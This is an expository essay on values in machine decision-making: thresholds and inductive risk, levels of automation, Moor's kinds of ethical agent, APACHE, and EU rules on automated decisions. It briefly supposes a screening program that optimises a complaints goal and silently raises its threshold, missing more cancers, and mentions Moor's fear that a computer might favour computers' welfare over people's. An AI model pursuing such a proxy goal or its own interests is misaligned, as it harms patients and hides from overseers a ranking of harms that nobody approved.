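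Finally, designers need a way to compare finished models. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses the F-beta measure, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags. Beta sets how much weight the second share gets relative to the first. Someone has to choose beta, and the choice can determine which model scores highest.

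### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science made much the same argument about thresholds long before machine learning became common. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They separated how scientists come up with an idea from how they justify it, hoping to keep the justification free of values.

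Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

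Rudner's argument doesn't require anyone to put a number on how bad a mistake would be, so it covers many decisions that the formula can't handle. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered too whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that, which is a question about their moral sensitivity.

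Johnson applies the argument to machine learning. A program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes might only switch on the lights in an office, where 75% accuracy would be annoying but tolerable. If it instead controls when a self-driving car brakes, its designers should demand near-perfect accuracy. The task and the images could be the same in both cases, so the data can't determine how accurate the program needs to be. Johnson also draws on Douglas's point that scientists must consider the consequences of other people relying on their word. A widely used program may influence far more people than any one scientist does.

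Inductive risk also affects what researchers conclude about a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to make their policies more effective and consistent. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may spend public money on systems that don't work and harm the people they were meant to help. So even deciding that a model is not good enough to use involves weighing one kind of mistake against another.

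### Who should set the threshold

Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson want designers to leave the choice to users wherever possible, for example with a switch between avoiding false positives and avoiding false negatives. A doctor checking for a dangerous disease will usually prefer false alarms to misses. A scientist who uses the same software to collect statistics may prefer the reverse, because later research will build on any false finding. Neither should have to work with the preference of an engineer who may have no medical training. Where a switch is impractical, the three say designers should at least disclose the assumption.

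They link the doctor's preference to Kantian ethics and the scientist's to utilitarianism. The link seems weak, because a utilitarian doctor would also have good reason to worry about missing a deadly disease, but the case for the switch doesn't depend on it.

The main objection to fixed thresholds in diagnostic AI is that the user is often not the person who will suffer from a mistake. Two women may have the same estimated risk of breast cancer, but one would accept several unnecessary biopsies to avoid a missed tumour, while the other is more afraid of treatment she doesn't need. A built-in threshold treats them alike, as does a doctor who doesn't ask what they prefer. Wynants and colleagues think patients' views of outcomes ultimately matter more than doctors', and note that the two tend to differ. The software could show the probability and let doctor and patient discuss it, or adjust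 its recommendation to what the patient has said about risk.

Yu and colleagues describe several ways to measure what patients want. In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble that brings either the same number of years in normal health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the patient has no preference between the two. If that happens at a 90% chance of normal health, the poor health has a value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (normal health). These values can supply the costs in the threshold formula. But the interviews take time, and the answers depend on how the interviewer frames the choice. Health services often use averages from population surveys instead, which again applies other people's values to the patient. Some patients also have no clear preference, so someone still has to choose a default.

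Patients' choices can affect other people too. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, false positives delay treatment for people who need it, which is a reason to let a public body set the threshold. In 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales, lowered its threshold for urgent cancer referral from a 5% risk to 3%. At the margin, this meant accepting about 32 referrals of people without cancer for each person with it, up from 19. Nicholson and colleagues report that NICE relied on clinical consensus, weighing earlier diagnosis against patients' anxiety and the burden on the health service.

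Nicholson and colleagues doubt that a single threshold suits every cancer. A cheap and fairly harmless test such as a chest X-ray could justify a lower threshold than an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body. They would use cost-effectiveness analysis to choose each threshold. That would make the trade-offs easier to see, but the analysts would still need to decide how much a health service should pay for an earlier diagnosis, as in the British trial of cervical screening.

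A public body has a good claim to set limits when extra tests use up appointments that other patients need. When the harm of a false alarm falls mostly on the patient, as with anxiety or an unnecessary operation, the patient has the better claim to choose within those limits. It is hard to think of a case where the designer should have the final say merely for having chosen first.

Language models make the values a system applies easier to change but harder to identify. Yu and colleagues imagine a 14-year-old boy, short for no known reason, whose family is considering growth hormone. The boy may think two extra centimetres are worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor or insurer may not. When the researchers gave the case to GPT-4, an older language model, they could instruct it to answer as the doctor, the insurer or the parents. The model's default advice reflects its training,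 including the judgements of people hired to write and rank sample answers. Only about 40 people did this work for InstructGPT, an early model. A doctor could not look up a single threshold that shows how the default advice weighs benefits against risks.

### Whether a designer can report only probabilities

In a well-known reply to the argument from inductive risk, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956), Jeffrey held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. He imagines testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. We might be confident enough to give it to pet monkeys but not to children. The hypothesis that the vaccine is safe contains no information about who will receive it, so a scientist can't say how bad a mistake would be. By the same reasoning, a designer could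 report that a patient has a 20% risk of disease without taking a position on what to do about it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which could also be mistaken. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not accepting anything. Johnson leaves open whether a computer could come close enough to an ideal reasoner for this answer to work. But even if a program only calculates, the people who released it accepted that its probabilities were good enough for patients and doctors to rely on.

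Jeffrey's division of labour has practical support. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, counting a miss 99 times as much as a false alarm. They either built that ratio into the training or trained the network as if all errors were equal and adjusted its predictions afterwards. The second method scored about 7% better on the measure that used the 99-to-1 ratio. They attribute this to heavy weights pushing all the predictions upwards, so that learning to tell doubtful images apart improves the network's training score less. The final yes-or-no classifications improved by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all, on average, for two other lung and heart conditions. Keeping the values out of training therefore did not worsen the results in these tests, and it lets users change the trade-off without retraining.

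But many systems can't just report a probability. A self-driving car has to brake or not, and the cervical scanner has to clear a slide or pass it on. Even when a person makes the decision, the designer must choose how to present the number. If our invented clinic's software had shown the 200 patients in the middle group in green rather than amber, it would in effect have set a threshold. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion on similar grounds, arguing that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Johnson also notes evidence that risk scores influence judges' rulings, whatever use the designers intended.

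A designer who reports only probabilities has already chosen the target and the features, and has taken a position on fairness between groups. Suppose our clinic's 1,000 patients all come from one district, and a second district has 300 patients with a risk of 0.6, 200 with a risk of 0.2 and 500 with a risk of 0.02. A given score means the same risk in both districts. With a threshold of 0.5, the clinic will wrongly flag 4.5% of the healthy people in the first district and 15.6% of those in the second.

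Johnson describes the same conflict over COMPAS, a program that gives US judges risk scores for defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Computer scientists then proved that no score can be equally well calibrated for two groups and also give them equal rates of false positives and false negatives when prediction is imperfect and the groups have different underlying rates of the predicted outcome. A designer who insists on calibrated probabilities therefore puts one kind of fairness ahead of the others before any judge sees a score.

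## Scales that run from advice to full decision

A program that reports only a probability leaves the decision to a judge, a doctor or a lender, at least officially. Other programs recommend an option, act unless somebody objects, or act without telling anyone. Engineers have used numbered scales to describe these arrangements since the 1970s. Philosophers later added scales for how far a machine takes moral considerations into account, which is separate from how much it decides.

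### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known scale while studying remotely operated underwater vehicles. A computer of the time could run a short routine, such as unscrewing a nut and putting it in a box, but nobody could build a robot that could handle unfamiliar jobs on the seabed alone. Designers therefore had to divide the work between computer and operator. Engineers usually cite the levels as reworded in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, roughly as follows.

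| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes the whole decision and acts on it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among those and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it and acts |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
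| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it selects the case for reporting | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts | Nothing |

The machine helps people decide from level 2 to level 5. From level 6 onwards, people delegate decisions to the machine, though at level 6 they can still stop it.

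Suppose a patient has been unconscious on a ventilator for two weeks, and someone has to decide whether to continue life support. At level 2, a program lists the options, such as continuing treatment, reviewing it after another week, or withdrawing it. The doctor still estimates the patient's chances, asks the family what the patient would have wanted, weighs the options and acts on the choice. At level 4, the program recommends withdrawal. The doctor has to judge that recommendation and notice anything the program left out, such as the patient having told her sister that she would want every chance. At level 5, the doctor makes the same judgement but only has to press a button for the machine to turn off the ventilator.

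At level 6, the program announces that it will withdraw treatment in an hour unless the doctor objects. The evidence and the recommendation may be the same as at level 5. But if the doctor is called away to an emergency and doesn't respond, the patient will die, whereas at level 5 she would have stayed on the ventilator. A program that continues treatment unless the doctor objects would also be at level 6. The level number doesn't show what happens if the doctor doesn't respond, which may be the most important feature of the design for this patient.

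At level 7, the doctor learns of the withdrawal afterwards. The choice among levels 7 to 10 affects only later patients, because nobody can reverse this patient's death. A hospital that always receives a report has a chance to find a mistake and correct the program.

The higher levels are much easier to accept when people can reverse a decision. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe a drive Colin Allen made from Texas to California, on which he first used a particular credit card near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer automatically flagged his account as suspicious, and an employee removed the flag after Allen phoned to explain. Allen and his co-authors then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied someone they loved a life-saving operation. Both systems could be equally automated, but a phone call the next day might be too late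 for the patient.

### Four functions instead of one

A single number can hide differences between the parts of a task, so Parasuraman and colleagues apply the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In an intensive-care unit, monitors might collect nearly all the measurements and a program might estimate the chance of survival, while the doctor and family choose what to do and a nurse does it. The cell scanner gathers and analyses information automatically for every slide, but chooses and acts alone only for the slides it clears.

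A system that only supplies information can still influence a moral choice. If monitors record oxygen levels but nobody enters the patient's wishes, or if a program predicts survival but not whether the patient will wake up, the doctor may give too much weight to what is on the screen.

Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design mainly by how well people perform with it, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and how much harm bad outcomes would do. These are sensible criteria for engineers, but they don't settle who is entitled to decide. A family could accept that a program predicts more accurately than the doctor and still think the choice was theirs.

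### Acting alone without registering moral facts

The ten levels and four functions also leave out whether a machine responds to anything morally important. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, call the software of the autonomous systems of their day "ethically blind" because it made decisions without explicit moral reasoning. They compare machines along two axes, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. As Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality* explains them, autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, and sensitivity concerns the inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little of both, because it responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace, but it does not register that the tenant is ill and that a cold night would be dangerous.

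A machine has operational morality when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and programmed suitable responses. The moral significance of its actions then lies entirely with the people who design and use it. For example, the designers of a robot that cares for elderly people can anticipate that a patient will refuse medication and decide in advance whether the robot should try again, call a nurse or leave the patient alone. A machine has functional morality when it can itself assess moral considerations when choosing what to do. Wallach argues in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that machines will need this ability once their designers can no longer predict how they will respond to new inputs.

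A machine can need functional morality without having it. Allen and colleagues give the example of the driverless trains of 2006, which already ran at airports and on some city lines. They call these trains "ethically oblivious". Such a train can drive and brake without a person approving each action, which puts it near the top of the ten-level scale. But if it were out of control and had to take either a track with five workers or a track with one child, its software would not compare the two outcomes morally.

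High autonomy with low moral sensitivity may be acceptable for a train. Allen and colleagues cite engineers who said driverless trains were safer than those driven by people, and on a closed track designers can foresee nearly everything that happens. The same combination is more worrying in a nursing home, where a robot could meet an unforeseen moral problem every day. Wallach also asks how a machine would recognize a morally significant situation, which is a matter of moral sensitivity.

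MedEthEx, an experimental program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, has the opposite combination. It gives advice on dilemmas in medical ethics but does not act on it. Wallach and Allen put both MedEthEx and an aircraft's autopilot in the region of functional morality. The autopilot's place there is hard to reconcile with the definition, because an autopilot has plenty of autonomy but does not assess moral considerations, so the two axes seem more useful than the regions drawn on them.

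### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor argued that computers can make decisions, and thirty years later his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* classified machines by how ethics enters into what they do. The classification has become a standard reference in machine ethics, the field that studies whether and how to give machines moral abilities.

- **Ethical impact agents** have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
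- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, like the alarm that warns pilots when they are near the ground. The built-in quality can also be a vice. A computer that a virus has configured to send spam is an implicit unethical agent.
- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
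- **Full ethical agents** can do this too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. Normal adult humans are Moor's main example.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, illustrate the lower kinds of ethical agent with a kettle. An ordinary kettle that can burn someone's hand is an ethical impact agent, though they doubt that "agent" is the right word. A kettle with a circuit-breaker that turns it off when it draws too much current is an implicit ethical agent, as is the cell scanner with its built-in threshold.

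The border between implicit and explicit agents is harder to find. Formosa and Ryan imagine a self-driving car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because this will maximise happiness. They classify it as an explicit ethical agent, though a very simplistic one. But, as with the two identical speed limiters, another company could write the same counting rule for a different reason, such as reducing its compensation payments. To count as acting from ethics, the car seems to need more than a rule for comparing two numbers. Formosa and Ryan accept that there may be marginal cases, and distinguish explicit agents that work in one domain from those that can handle moral problems in general.

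Moor's kinds of agent are separate from levels of automation. MedEthEx comes close to being an explicit agent but only gives advice, while an implicit agent such as the driverless train can act with nobody watching. Moor's earlier distinction between ability and power also applies, since a person could reasonably prefer to choose her own meals even if a robot were competent to choose them.

Moor suggests judging whether a machine has become a competent explicit agent by comparing its decisions with people's or asking it to justify them. He thinks justifications are the more credible evidence because people so often disagree about ethics. This was reasonable in 2009, when even a sophisticated explicit agent was still science fiction, but it is less convincing now that a language model can persuasively defend either side of a dilemma. A good justification shows that a system can produce moral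 reasons, but not that those reasons determined its decision.

### Objections to putting automation on a line

Many researchers think that the ten-level scale gives designers a misleading picture of their choices. The roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues argue in *Coactive Design* (2014) that people and machines often depend on each other throughout a task, so dividing the task between them misses much of the work. They want designers to ask whether each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary. In the life-support case, a doctor might ask how the prognosis would change if the patient's kidneys recovered, correct a wrong entry, and ask for a new estimate after the family has visited. This is level 4 because the doctor accepts or rejects a recommendation at the end, but it would still be level 4 if the doctor had no way of questioning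 the recommendation.

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that more automation need not mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and recommends that designers usually aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, can automate a great deal while giving the surgeon finer control over an incision. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and little human control, since they must act before anyone could intervene. Playing the piano has high human control and little automation, because people play in order to exercise that control. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little of either.

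The land mine is particularly hard to place on the ten levels. It is a simple device with hardly any automation in Shneiderman's sense, but once laid, it kills without anyone approving each death. On a scale of who makes the final decision, it belongs near the top. Even a simple machine can therefore be given a large share of a moral decision.

Defenders of the scale can reply that its inventors never meant it to describe everything. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that the published descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected". The four-function model already allows a design to automate some functions much more than others, which covers many of Shneiderman's examples. A camera can focus automatically while the photographer decides what to photograph. Shneiderman acknowledges that the four functions refine the scale but thinks the underlying message is still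 that designers should aim for full automation.

Experimental evidence also supports the defenders' claim that it matters which part of a task a designer automates. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had people perform a simulated control task while a computer took over different parts of it. When the computer selected among the options, people had a lower workload and a better awareness of the situation, although overall performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated the options together than when either did it alone. This last result also supports Johnson and colleagues, because nobody could have predicted it from a scale that puts shared work halfway between two extremes.

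Such experiments may not be a good guide to real control rooms. *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a report in EE World, describes a special journal issue on whether research methods have kept up with automated vehicles. The issue opened with a paper by Kaber himself on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation. In a response, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what happens there. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments. By this stage, both sides accepted that how well people and automation work together depends on more than the level of automation.

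The scale still seems useful for a single decision with two possible outcomes. A doctor and a program can share the analysis in many ways, but if they reach opposite conclusions about whether to continue life support, only one conclusion can prevail, and the scale shows whose. Shneiderman's second axis helps when control comes from someone other than the doctor or the program. Suppose the patient had written, while well, that she wanted no more than two weeks on a ventilator, and a program carried out that instruction automatically. She would have had a great deal of control over the outcome and her doctor very little. Describing a system as having "high human control" is therefore incomplete without specifying which person has that control.

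### APACHE and the difference between official and actual levels

A system's actual level of automation can differ from the one in its manual, because it also depends on how much time people have, what they know and what happens to them if they disagree with the machine. In 2003, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had a veto (level 6) but only ten seconds to use it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that choosing a level of automation, which can look purely technical, has ethical consequences that designers may not notice. One is that users may come to feel that the machine is in charge and stop feeling accountable for the result.

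The best-known example in medicine is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a system for predicting deaths in intensive care. APACHE II, which appeared in 1985, combines twelve routine measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, with the patient's age and chronic illnesses to give a score from 0 to 71. An equation can convert this score into an estimated risk of dying in hospital. Of the four functions, APACHE performs only the analysis of information, and it makes no recommendation.

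*Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (Friedman and Kahn, 1992) considers how hospitals might use APACHE in deciding when to withdraw life support. The system's designers meant it for consultation, but Friedman and Kahn feared that this would not last. As doctors came to trust its predictions, consulting APACHE could become normal practice, and so could acting on what it predicted. A doctor who wanted to continue treating a patient with a very poor score would then have to justify going against both the system and colleagues. The doctor would have little practical power to disagree, even though no one had changed the software or announced that it now made decisions. The law could add to the pressure, because the computer keeps a record of its advice and a lawyer could later ask why the doctor ignored it.

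A large trial soon gave some reason to doubt this forecast of how people would behave. The researchers in SUPPORT, an American study of seriously ill hospital patients that reported in 1995, gave doctors computer estimates of their patients' chances of survival. Specially trained nurses also helped doctors, patients and families discuss the prognosis and the patient's wishes. William Knaus, APACHE's main developer, helped lead the study. The doctors did not write orders against resuscitation any earlier than those in a control group, and their patients who died did not spend less time in intensive care or on a ventilator beforehand. The doctors apparently gave the predictions much less weight than Friedman and Kahn had feared.

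So an official level can overstate a machine's influence as well as understate it. In SUPPORT, the program officially assisted doctors, but many of their decisions may have been much the same without it. The trial doesn't show that doctors would resist a system they had used for ten years or one their hospital expected them to follow, the conditions that worried Friedman and Kahn.

A hospital could try to find the actual level by counting how often doctors disagree with the program. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because doctors who never disagree may be following it blindly or may be using an excellent program. It would help to look at the cases in which the program was wrong. If doctors usually catch its mistakes, they are still making the decision. If they accept good and bad recommendations equally often, their approval contributes very little, whatever the manual says.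 (Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine without looking for contrary evidence automation bias.)

### How European law separates advice from decision

Lawmakers have to draw a line somewhere on the scale, because a person either has a legal right or doesn't. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Organisations that rely on the contract or consent exceptions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

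Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, an organization might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Level 5 of the ten-level scale therefore does not count as human decision-making if the person always approves the computer's recommendation.

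A different problem arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

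In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, people would lose the protection of Article 22. They would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not have the information to give one.

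This is very close to Friedman and Kahn's argument about APACHE. Classified by function, SCHUFA only analyses information, and the bank chooses and acts, but the court considered how much the analysis determined the outcome. The ruling gives no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, so a bank that weighs the score against income and savings might fall on either side. But the ruling does mean a company can't avoid Article 22 merely by calling its product advice.

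In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held in February 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which will weigh the competing interests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

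The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts systems largely by their use and the risk they pose, and it lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The Act does not use Moor's categories, and a credit-scoring system can fall under the strictest rules for permitted systems without any ability to reason about ethics. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses how useful Moor's typology still is for regulation in light of the Act.

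The Act also distinguishes between assisting a decision and making one. A system on the high-risk list can lose that status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the outcome. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so a credit agency could not claim it by arguing that lenders make their own decisions.

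Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

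Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Cummings, however, suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Separate checks should reduce this problem, though each person will still know that someone else is checking.

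## Arguments about which moral decisions may be handed to machines

One possible justification for a law that keeps people involved in certain decisions is that machines make those decisions badly. If so, the law may become unnecessary as machines improve. Another is that machines should not make those decisions even if they would make them well. Philosophers have defended both views, and it isn't always clear which one a particular argument supports.

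### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor thought a computer's competence should be judged on evidence. Where the standards are fuzzy, this means examining the computer's reasons, much as we would judge a professor's grading by asking why an essay got a B. Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules, each with a set of conditions and a conclusion, and could show a doctor which rules had led to its advice. Experts sometimes disagree about the right treatment, but in a preliminary evaluation they found 75% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable.

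After discussing competence, Moor considered three plausible rules for limiting even competent computers and rejected them all.

Moor first considers the rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that decided which shoe they put on first would make their lives worse, even if it decided well. But if a computer could diagnose and treat illness so much better than people that it would save many lives, Moor thinks those lives would outweigh people's wish to keep making the decisions.

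The second rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor replies that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space journeys, is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers than to make people do it.

The third rule is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor imagines that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the accident rate rises sharply whenever people take over. There would then be a strong moral case for removing the override.

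These counterexamples all depend on consequences. Moor calls this an instrumental view, on which we should use a computer wherever doing so would better serve our goals and values. The view is less convincing when the person who wants to decide is the one whose life the decision affects. If doctors want to keep choosing treatments that a computer would choose better, their patients' lives matter far more than their wish. But most people think a competent adult may refuse an operation even when refusing is a mistake. Moor could reply that this freedom is one of our basic values and belongs in the calculation. That seems right, but it gives the first rule more weight in such cases than the example of the shoes suggests.

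In the argument against the third rule, Moor's example supports removing passengers' control over a single journey, but not the public's control over whether to have such cars at all. Passengers who cannot take the wheel may still belong to a public that can order the cars off the road.

### The limit on setting goals and priorities

Moor argued that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or what priority each should have. These goals include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. We use them to judge every other decision, including the decision to use a computer, so we would have no further standard for checking a computer's choice of them. Moor feared that a computer might, for example, promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. He thought this limit would rule out very little, because people rarely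 change their basic goals.

A threshold ranks one harm against another. When a machine applies a threshold, whether the machine or its designer decided the priority depends on where the threshold came from.

Suppose a laboratory decides that missing a diseased slide is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and an engineer sets the threshold to match. Moor should have no objection, because the laboratory chose the priority and the machine only applies it. Now suppose the engineer leaves the program at a default that treats both errors as equally bad. Nobody at the laboratory has decided the priority, and neither has the machine, which never compared the two harms. This doesn't break Moor's rule, which only forbids computers to decide, but patients are still subject to a weighting of harms that nobody responsible for them has approved.

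The machine comes closest to deciding a priority when it can adjust its own threshold in pursuit of some other goal. If the laboratory set it to minimise complaints, for example, the program would learn to raise its threshold and miss more disease. Women who have had a needless biopsy know about it and may complain, while women with a missed cancer may not find out for years. The program would have arrived at this ranking of harms from a goal that people chose, and the laboratory's staff might be appalled to discover it.

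Moor could say that the ranking of misses against false alarms isn't a *basic* priority, but agreeing that life and peace of mind both matter doesn't settle whether a miss is five or forty times as bad as a false alarm. If Moor's limit covers only the most general goals, almost any system will satisfy it. If it covers every ranking of one serious harm against another, it rules out much of what machines now do, unless a person has approved the ranking. Since no biopsy can show that a ratio is correct, Moor's reason for the limit favours the broader reading.

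Moor held that whenever a computer makes decisions, people must keep asking how its competence has been demonstrated and why, given our values, it is better than a human decision-maker. He worried that economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

### Weizenbaum's objection

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wanted to exclude computers from whole areas of life, including the courts and psychiatry. In the passage Moor quotes, Weizenbaum accepts that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions there, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. He thought computers would always be outsiders to human concerns, as people can be outsiders to another culture.

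Moor answers that an outsider may lack information without lacking competence. A visiting doctor may treat an illness better than anyone who grew up in the community, and a computer may be good at choosing drugs for infections even though it never gets one. Moor also finds it unclear whether Weizenbaum uses "bases" to mean a computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer. A computer might one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. That may never happen, but Moor sees no way to prove in advance that it can't.

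Moor's argument about competence is a good reply to the claim that computers must judge badly, but Weizenbaum had already allowed that their decisions might be correct. The remaining disagreement is about who should have the power to decide. A defendant might reasonably want a judge who lives under the same laws and could go to prison for breaking them. Moor could accept this without changing his view of competence, because he grants that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make some decisions.

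### Whether anyone can write down what morality requires

Graff offers a more specific reason to doubt machines' competence. He draws on John McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum, philosophers who took up Aristotle's view of moral judgement in the late twentieth century. All four held that no set of rules could fully specify which features of a situation matter morally and how. McDowell argued that however carefully someone drew up such a code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases.

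Nussbaum argues that rules can mention only features that could recur. A good friend responds partly to a history that only the two friends share, which no general rule could describe. Hampshire thought that no description of a situation is complete. Wiggins compared moral thinking to a practical skill, which people may have without being able to state what it involves. On this view, people often see what a situation requires without working it out from principles, much as they recognise a face.

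Graff applies this to a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. Its designers might include a rule that the robot alerts his family if he refuses and going without the medicine raises his risk of a lethal disease. But whether it should alert them depends on how clearly he is thinking and whether his relatives are overbearing. The designers could add that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but they would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern from visits, remarks and tones of voice, and those rules would run into the same difficulty.

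The designers could instead train the robot on examples. Suppose a man who must avoid gluten tends to forget, and the robot learns to stop him from ordering bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot may block that too, because it has learned what forbidden food looks like but not why it is harmful. Graff explains this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many patterns. People usually settle on the same pattern because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. Graff takes this to include similar bodies, feelings and upbringings, which a computer lacks.

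People make moral mistakes too. Graff replies that we can explain a mistake to a person and look for signs that the person has understood, whereas retraining a neural network gives no such sign. Language models make this contrast less sharp, because a user can now explain to one why the new bread is safe and ask it to restate the point. But a good restatement doesn't show that the system will handle the next unfamiliar food correctly, so Graff's doubt about the evidence remains. Good results on written moral cases don't fully answer him either, because the writer of each case has already chosen which parts of the scene to describe, and making that choice is much of the skill in question.

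Graff would allow machines to make some moral decisions. He accepts that self-driving cars could be worth having even if they sometimes chose wrongly, provided they saved many lives. Apart from such cases, he thinks machines are best suited to public decisions that should be impersonal and leave officials no discretion. His example is disaster triage, where medical staff must ration treatment among too many patients. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for this.

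His cautionary example comes from the Netherlands, where between 2004 and 2019 the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most had made innocent administrative errors. Several politicians and journalists attributed the scandal partly to officials relying on checklists and algorithms instead of individual judgement. Like Moor, Graff sets a limit. The one decision he would never give to a machine is whether to hand over a task in the first place.

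### Whether a machine can act for moral reasons

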